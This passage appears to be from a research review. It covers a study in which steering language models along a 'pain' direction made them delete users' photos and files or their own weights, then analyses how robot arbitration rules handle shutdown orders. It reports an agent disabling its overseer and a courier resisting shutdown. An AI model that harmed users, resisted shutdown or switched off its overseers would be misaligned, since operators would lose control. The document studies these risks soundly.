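| "Relieves your pain", but… | 32B, unsteered | 32B, pain | 72B, unsteered | 72B, pain |
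|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes the next answer worse | 0.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 67.6% |
| deletes the user's files | 0% | 30.2% | 0.2% | 56.1% |
| gives the user a painful zap | 1.5% | 52.2% | 0.7% | 66.6% |
| deletes another model's weights | 0.5% | 53.7% | 4.0% | 62.1% |
| deletes the user's poems and photos | 0% | 54.7% | 0% | 70.8% |

The 7B model chose harmful buttons in 20–49% of trials even without steering, so it is a poor test of what steering does.

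### Were the models seeking relief?

These figures resemble the behavior of an animal giving up more and more to get a painkiller, and the first headlines presented them that way. McRae's *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (2026) and Euronews' *Can AI feel pain?* (2026) both reported that models harmed users to escape a pain-like state. Salvaggio points out that such headlines stayed online after the researchers had dropped the claim. Lake's *'Disconcerting': Researchers found a ‘pain’ signal inside AI models* (2026) was closer to the current version. It reported that the signal "overrode the models' safeguards" and that the study does not show AI can suffer.

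A model that seeks relief should choose it when doing so has no downside. When the choice was between relief and a switch connected to nothing, the unsteered 32B model chose relief 86% of the time, but the model steered towards pain chose it only 56% of the time.

Promises of relief seemed to make the harmful button less attractive, contrary to what one would expect. The steered 32B model chose to delete the photos in 75% of trials with no promise of relief, 62% with a promise to relieve the user's pain, and 55% with a promise to relieve its own.

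How often the models pressed the relief button again is only weak evidence that they were seeking relief. The button switched off the steering in some trials and secretly did nothing in others. The two larger models pressed a harmful relief button again in 24–72% of trials when it had worked and in 88–97% when it had not, which fits relief-seeking. But steering the 32B model in a random direction produced almost as large a gap (52 percentage points, compared with 58 for pain). Switching off any disruptive steering probably restores the model's usual reluctance to cause harm, which would explain the gap without any relief.

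Other learned states can produce behavior closer to escape. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) steered the language model OLMo-2-32B along a general valence direction and gave it a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment". The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% at half that strength, 7% under random steering and 4–5% under positive steering. When Tagliabue and colleagues repeated the test with the pain direction, the model used the tool on 2–5% of turns, less often than under random steering (7–9%).

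Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the pain direction might correspond to passive coping, as when an animal stops trying to escape pain after learning that it cannot. This fits the steered models' text about worthlessness, but the idea is hard to test because a state unrelated to pain would also produce no attempts at relief.

### What steering disrupted

Further experiments removed the promise of relief altogether. The table shows how often the 32B model chose the first option in each pair under different kinds of steering:

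| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Delete the photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Delete the photos or the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
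| Send a false answer or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| End the conversation or continue it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

The study's main result combines these tests with the first choice, where the 72B model chose the harmful option 51% of the time under pain steering. Overall, the rate of harmful choices was 51–94% with steering and 0–5% without it.

The 32B model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly under pain steering and 137 without it, so steering did not simply impair the model overall. The 72B model is less reliable evidence, because steering cut its accuracy on simple two-option questions from 100% to 76.5%.

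Most disturbances of the same size had less effect than pain. The researchers tried 100 more random directions on four of these choices, and at most five matched pain on any one choice. Fear had no more effect than random directions in the 32B model. Sadness, however, produced many harmful choices when the alternative was doing nothing or deleting spam. Pain and sadness differed most clearly when the alternative was turning on a lamp.

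"Disrupted harm avoidance" may not fully explain the steered model's behavior. If steering only removed harm avoidance, the model should choose between deleting photos and deleting spam about equally often, but it chose the photos 94% of the time. A consistent preference for harm doesn't fit the results either. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering seems to pull its answer towards the harmful option whatever the question, and the study does not establish why.

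The effect was also limited to certain kinds of harm, since the steered model almost never chose to lie to the user. No instruction forbade the model to delete the photos, so the experiment tested an inhibition learned in training rather than obedience to an explicit instruction. One pair of options came closer to testing obedience by having the model either carry out a harmful request or decline it. Steering with the pain direction raised compliance from 9% to 60%, but sadness raised it to 58% and random directions to 41%, so this effect was hardly specific to pain.

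### Why self-deletion counts against a survival drive

The steered 32B model deleted its own weights as often as it deleted the user's photos when the alternative was doing nothing. An agent with a simple survival drive should protect itself when something resembling pain signals danger.

Some results suggest that the model did not delete itself to escape the pain. If it were trying to escape, it should also have taken free relief more often or ended the conversation in more than 4% of trials, and deleting someone else's photos would not have helped. Threats of shutdown activated the fear direction (+0.70) much more than the pain direction (+0.23), and steering towards fear did not make self-deletion more common than random steering did.

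These models may still have a drive for self-preservation. Without steering, the 32B model chose self-deletion in at most 5% of trials, which could reflect a weak survival drive that steering overcame, or the same reluctance that kept it from deleting the photos.

### From steering to ordinary use

Ferrara repeated the harm-only tests on the 7B and 32B models with and without the fine-tuning. Without it, the 32B model still deleted the photos instead of turning on the lamp in 80% of trials under pain and 29% under sadness, so the effect does not depend on fine-tuning. But in the version with relief buttons, the same model chose to delete the photos in 92% of trials when that button came first and 16% when it came second, so much of the effect in that version was a shift towards the first option.

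At half the usual steering strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the usual strength, they again depended on which button came first. The main results use a strength near the top of the range in which the model still answers coherently.

Steering can show what a model would do if its internal activity reached a certain level, but not whether ordinary use ever produces that level. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with 140 conversations in which a user manipulated, insulted or dismissed the model. These conversations activated the pain direction without steering, yet in 560 trials the model never chose to delete the photos. This is reassuring about a single extreme action, but we can infer less from it about milder misconduct or much longer conversations.

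The researchers also removed the direction, and 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users much as before. The models had shown little distress to begin with, so the removal could change little.

If such a state arose in use, asking the model would probably not reveal it. When Ferrara asked Qwen 2.5 32B whether anything about its state had changed, it named pain in none of 2,880 trials with pain steering and after none of 373 harmful choices. Yet a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could tell pain from sadness more than 99% of the time. Berg and Kaiser saw a similar mismatch in OLMo, which wrote that it had no personal experiences in the same turn that it used the tool to clear its negative steering. An operator would learn more from monitoring the activations, as Anthropic suggests for desperation in Claude.

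## One conflict under five arbitration rules

Researchers could not determine what made the steered language models choose to delete a user's photos. In an agent with designed drives, a developer can usually look up the rule that settles a conflict. Changing that rule can change what the agent does, even if its drives and instructions stay the same.

Suppose the courier robot has 15% of its charge left and an order to finish a delivery. The delivery will use 10 percentage points, and the trip from the address to the nearest charger will use another 8. If the courier delivers first, it will run out of charge 3 points short of the charger, and someone will have to fetch it. If it charges first, the parcel will be late. The numbers are invented.

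### Interrupts and weighted sums

The simplest rule is an interrupt like Simon's, which makes the courier drop its task and go to the charger whenever its charge is below 20%. That is sensible here, because delivering the parcel and then reaching a charger would take 18 points, more than the courier has. But the rule ignores the route. If the address were 3 points away, with a charger 2 points beyond it, the courier would still abandon the delivery, even though it could deliver the parcel and reach the charger with 10 points left.

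A weighted sum, as in LeCun's cost module, compares the two options on one scale. Let the instruction be worth 0.6. The energy urge is 0.85, the distance from a full charge, and the designer multiplies it by a weight:

deliver = 0.6

charge = weight × 0.85

Delivering and charging are equally weighted when the drive's weight is 0.6 / 0.85, or about 0.71. Below that the courier delivers, and above it the courier charges. A strong enough drive can therefore outweigh any instruction. The designer could keep the weight below 0.6 so that the energy drive alone never outweighs the delivery, but several drives together still might. If the charger is under a roof and the courier also has a drive to stay dry, the two drives could add up to more than 0.6.

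Under the sum, the courier can also change course partway through a trip. With a weight of 0.65, it sets off for the address, but its urge to recharge grows as it drives. At a charge of about 7.7%, the urge outweighs the instruction and the courier turns back, having covered almost three-quarters of the distance. If it reaches the charger, it leaves again as soon as its charge rises above 7.7%, even though the trip to the address uses 8 points of charge.

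Adding a bonus for the current task, which works like MicroPsi's selection threshold, reduces this dithering. If the courier is already delivering and the bonus is 0.1, delivery is worth 0.7, and the weight at which the courier switches rises to about 0.82. However, the bonus may also make the courier persist when delivering no longer makes sense. With a weight of 0.7, the courier would turn back after using less than one point of charge if there were no bonus, but with the bonus it never turns back and ends up stranded.

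### Strict orders and changes in planning

BOID-style rankings use no weights. If instructions rank above self-preservation, the courier delivers the parcel and is stranded, even if the parcel is trivial. If the order is reversed, it charges first. In both cases the agent may neglect everything lower in the ranking. A courier whose top priority was to maximise its charge would never leave the charger, so the designer would have to rank something like "keep at least 20% charge" first.

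With modulation, low charge changes only how far ahead the courier plans. Suppose its only goal is to deliver this parcel and later ones. If it plans only the next 12 points of travel, the plan ends soon after the delivery and shows no battery problem, so the courier delivers without charging first. If it plans 20 points ahead, it finds that the battery will run out after 15 and that it will miss its later deliveries, so it charges first. An operator who knew the courier's goal but not its planning distance could not predict whether it would charge first.

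### An order to shut down

Now suppose the operator cancels the delivery and tells the courier to shut down immediately. The new order is also worth 0.6, and the courier can't charge while it is off.

| Rule | Does the courier shut down at once? |
|---|---|
| Interrupt at 20% | No, it charges first |
| Weighted sum | Only if the energy weight is below about 0.71 |
| Weighted sum with a bonus | Only if the weight is below about 0.71, or 0.59 if it is already on its way to charge |
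| Instructions first | Yes |
| Self-preservation first | No |
| Modulation | It depends on the courier's goals and how far ahead it plans |

The bonus made the courier more likely to finish its delivery, but it can also make the courier harder to shut down. If the courier was between jobs and already heading for the charger, the bonus raises the value of charging. It would be worse if the software failed to cancel the delivery. Delivery would then be worth 0.7 and shutdown 0.6, so the courier would keep delivering even without an energy drive.

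When self-preservation ranks first, the result depends on what the drive protects. A courier that must keep at least 20% charge will recharge and then obey the order to shut down, but one that must keep running will never obey it.

Under modulation, a courier whose only goal is to carry out its latest order shuts down when told to, no matter how far ahead it plans. A courier that also values future deliveries has a reason to stay on if its plan extends far enough to include them. Planning further ahead kept this courier from running out of charge, but also gives it a motive for the instrumental self-preservation that Omohundro described.

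Of the five rules, only the strict ranking that puts instructions first guarantees obedience in this example, but it also strands the courier for a trivial parcel. A designer could instead rank shutdown orders first, self-preservation second and ordinary deliveries below both. The courier would then charge before delivering but still shut down when told to. The ranking would also have to cover the courier's earlier choices, because a robot that avoided its operator would never receive the order.

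### Tyrrell's simulated animal

The courier's dilemma shows how the rules differ but not how well they work in an agent with many needs. Toby Tyrrell tested this at the University of Edinburgh in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (1993), using a simulated world in which a small animal had to find food and water, avoid predators and hazards, stay clean, sleep in its den at night and find mates. Its senses were unreliable, and it sometimes carried out actions incorrectly. The score was the number of times it mated before it died.

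Tyrrell ran each mechanism about 1,650 times in each of four versions of this world:

| Mechanism | How it chooses | Average matings |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton | Every need votes on every action | 8.31 |
| Drives | The strongest drive takes control | 6.23 |
| Hierarchical decision structure | The strongest need takes control, then one branch of behaviour beneath it | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | Pressure builds up until something releases it | 2.71 |
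| Maes | Activation spreads through a network of goals and actions | 0.25 |

The best mechanism resembles a weighted sum, and its main advantage is that it can find compromises. If there is food to the west and a hazard to the north, an animal controlled only by its need to avoid the hazard runs south. If hunger also influences its direction, it can go west, closer to the food without approaching the hazard. Similarly, the courier might find a charger near its route, which it would miss if it could only choose between "deliver" and "charge".

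However, Tyrrell's first version of this mechanism, which simply added up the votes, scored zero. Many needs voted for movement, and nothing made the animal prefer eating food to walking towards it. Tyrrell then added penalties for options with delayed or uncertain benefits, and changed the sum so that the strongest votes for and against an action counted most. The final version's success is therefore evidence for a carefully adjusted way of combining needs, not for weighted sums in general.

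The poor result for the Lorenz model, named after the biologist Konrad Lorenz, shows a risk of using drives that build up over time. In this model, an unmet need adds pressure at every step, like water filling a tank. The pressure could stay high after the need had passed, or remain low when the need was serious. In the first version, the pressure to mate grew until it outweighed even the need to escape predators. Tyrrell limited the pressure but could not make it match the animal's needs. The ordinary drives model calculated each drive from the animal's current state and did much better.

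Tyrrell cautioned against reading much into small differences, because he had tuned every mechanism by hand. The gap between 6.23 and 6.11, for example, is weak evidence of which design is better. The large failures are more informative because he traced them to specific features of the mechanisms.

### A fixed order in the same world

None of Tyrrell's mechanisms used a fixed ranking like BOID's, but Joanna Bryson later tested one in the same simulation. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, she gave the animal a list of behaviours in order of priority, each with a trigger. At every step, the animal performed the highest-ranked behaviour whose trigger was active. Escaping from predators came first, followed by mating, returning home in the evening, looking around for danger and using resources such as food.

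| World | Fixed order | Tyrrell's best mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 |
| Less reliable navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 |

The fixed order did better in three worlds and worse in the fourth, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. When Bryson made food scarcer, the fixed order's lead in the standard world grew, with scores of 8.17 against 4.77, but it still did worse in the fourth world.

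The triggers help explain why this animal did not neglect its lower priorities. Mating ranked above eating, but its trigger was active only when the animal sensed a mate. Going home and looking for predators each switched off for at least five steps after the animal had acted on them, so it could do other things. A courier could use the same method to check its surroundings often and still have time for other tasks.

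Bryson's design was also simpler, with 26 thresholds compared to the 264 weights in Tyrrell's, but it still needed tuning. The animal often imagined predators, so it wasted time fleeing if the trigger was too sensitive, but it got killed if the trigger was not sensitive enough. Bryson tried random settings for six of the thresholds in 4,400 simulations, and the best set improved the average score by 25%. Even with a fixed ranking, then, important decisions depend on how the triggers are set. An operator who checked only the order of the courier's priorities would not know how easily its battery alarm went off.

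Bryson also had the advantage of knowing which score to beat, and adjusted the animal after seeing where it did badly. Still, the results show that an agent can perform well without combining every need at every step, even in a dangerous, changing world.

### When persistence becomes dangerous

The current-task bonus is closely related to the *latch*. As Bryson (2008) explains in *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection*, a latch has one threshold at which a drive takes control and another at which it gives up control. A courier with a latch might start charging at 20% and continue until 80%, instead of leaving at 21%.

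Gaudl and Bryson (2014), in *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, tested what happens when something interrupts an agent that uses a latch. They compared two kinds of latch with their own mechanism, ERGo, which they designed for characters in computer games. Their simulated agents needed food and water, which were in different places. An agent used 0.1 units of each per time step and died if either ran out. It could spend its remaining time grooming other agents or exploring.

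An ordinary latch keeps the agent on its current task after an interruption, while a flexible latch makes it reconsider whether the task is still worth continuing. ERGo gives each goal an activation level that rises steadily and drops when the agent achieves the goal. The goal with the highest activation controls the agent, and an urgent need can make the corresponding goal's activation rise much faster.

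Without interruptions, all the agents survived. As interruptions became more frequent, most agents with the ordinary latch died because they persisted with actions that no longer helped. More agents survived with the flexible latch, and those with ERGo had the lowest death rate. ERGo still did better than the flexible latch as Gaudl and Bryson raised the number of interruptions to 20 per completed behaviour. Agents using ERGo groomed less, though, so its advantage was mainly in survival.

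ERGo's rising activation resembles the pressure in the Lorenz model, which did badly in Tyrrell's tests. It probably worked here partly because food and water ran down at a constant rate, so the time since an agent last ate was a good guide to its hunger. The urgency signal also let the agent respond to its actual condition. A courier's battery drains faster on hills and in cold weather, so a timer alone would be less reliable.

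These results suggest giving the courier a bonus that it reconsiders when circumstances change. If a road closure adds 5 points to the delivery, having already started is a poor reason for the courier to continue.

### Learning a strict order

Agents that learn by reinforcement usually combine several objectives into one reward. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that in autonomous driving this obscures which objectives matter more and often produces behaviour that violates safety constraints. *Lexicographic* reinforcement learning tries to keep the objectives in a strict order, so that a lower one can influence the choice only among options that are good enough on every higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which compare the second letters of two words only if the first letters match.

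A very large weight on safety can have the same effect as a strict order if the possible differences come in fixed steps. If the courier counts collisions in whole numbers and can never be more than 100 minutes late, a penalty of 101 per collision always outweighs the delay. But if the courier measures risk on a continuous scale, then for any finite weight, some differences in risk are too small to outweigh the delay. Under a strict order, the courier must still prefer the safer route, even if its risk is lower by only a millionth. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves that no set of weights can guarantee the best plan under a strict order in such cases.

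A strict order would be impractical for the same reason, since the courier could take an enormous detour to avoid a negligible risk. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore add a tolerance to the order in *LPPG-RL*. The agent finds the best achievable result on its top objective, keeps every policy that comes within a set distance of that result, and then chooses among these by the next objective. If punctuality ranked first with a tolerance of ten minutes, the courier could charge before the delivery if this made it no more than ten minutes late. With a tolerance of zero, it would have to deliver first.

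Their learning method calculates how each objective would change the agent's policy, then removes any part of a lower-priority objective's change that would make a higher-priority one worse. If no change is compatible with all the objectives, it drops the lowest-priority one and tries again. In a simulated navigation task, the method did better than two earlier lexicographic methods. By default it sets the tolerance on each learning step to zero, so it avoids the careful threshold tuning that earlier methods needed.

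*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn only from recorded data, so they don't have to make dangerous mistakes during training. The agent first learns to reduce unsafe outcomes, such as collisions, and then learns to increase its reward while keeping those outcomes within a set limit. In simulated robotics and driving tasks, it had fewer safety violations and better performance than methods that balance safety and reward at the same time.

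The second stage is less strict than its name suggests. It subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward, and raises this penalty when the total cost exceeds the budget. The agent is therefore always learning from a weighted sum, although the weight changes. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the average safety cost after the first stage, with an error that halves when the data quadruples. For the second stage, they assume that the agent keeps what it learned about safety, and rely on experiments to support this. A limit on the average cost also allows an occasional serious accident.

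A check at the moment of action can be stricter. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) studies a small simulated world in which an agent has its own task but must also bring people water. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable its consequences are for the people affected. The agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5. If none do, it may choose only among the least harmful. It uses its own reward only to choose among the permitted actions.

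Balogh proves that this veto holds however large the agent's own reward becomes, provided that the measure is correct and later learning cannot alter it. Multiplying the reward by the acceptability score does not guarantee this. If a harmful action scores 0.2 and a harmless one scores 1, the agent will choose the harmful action when its reward is more than five times that of the harmless one.

The measure also has to account for later harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and someone needs a drink within two steps. If the agent spends one step on its own task, it harms nobody immediately but has too little time left to replace the water and serve it. When Balogh removed this part of the measure, the agent caused harm it could have avoided. With the full mechanism, it caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

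The guarantee holds only in worlds where the designer has specified the relevant situations in advance. Balogh also has no general result on whether an agent that could remove the veto would choose to keep it. In a version where the agent could switch off its overseer during training, it did so when the reward for caring about others was too small relative to its own reward. This is close to the courier's shutdown problem, since an agent that can disable its operator's controls can do so before an unwanted order arrives.

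### Why a language model has no rule to look up

In all these designs, a developer can point to a threshold, a weight or a ranking. In a language model, none of the billions of weights is the value of an instruction or the strength of a drive. The same network interprets the order, represents any danger and produces the answer, and its designers did not write a separate step that compares "obey" with "protect yourself". Gaudl and Bryson cite this lack of transparency as one reason it is hard to adjust a neural network's choices in a particular way.

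Researchers can still test a model's behaviour by describing the courier's dilemma to it many times, lowering the charge a little each time, and recording when it stops delivering. If it always switched at 20%, its behaviour would look like an interrupt. But a threshold estimated from one set of prompts may not apply to another, because rewording the order or listing the options differently might move it, just as swapping two buttons changed the steered model's choices in Ferrara's test.

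Asking the model for its priorities does not solve the problem, because it might not act on its answer. Activation steering can show that an internal state influences a choice, but this does not identify the whole rule.

A developer can still add an explicit rule outside the model, like the separate monitor for laboratory robots described earlier. An operator could inspect that rule but not how the model decides which actions to propose.
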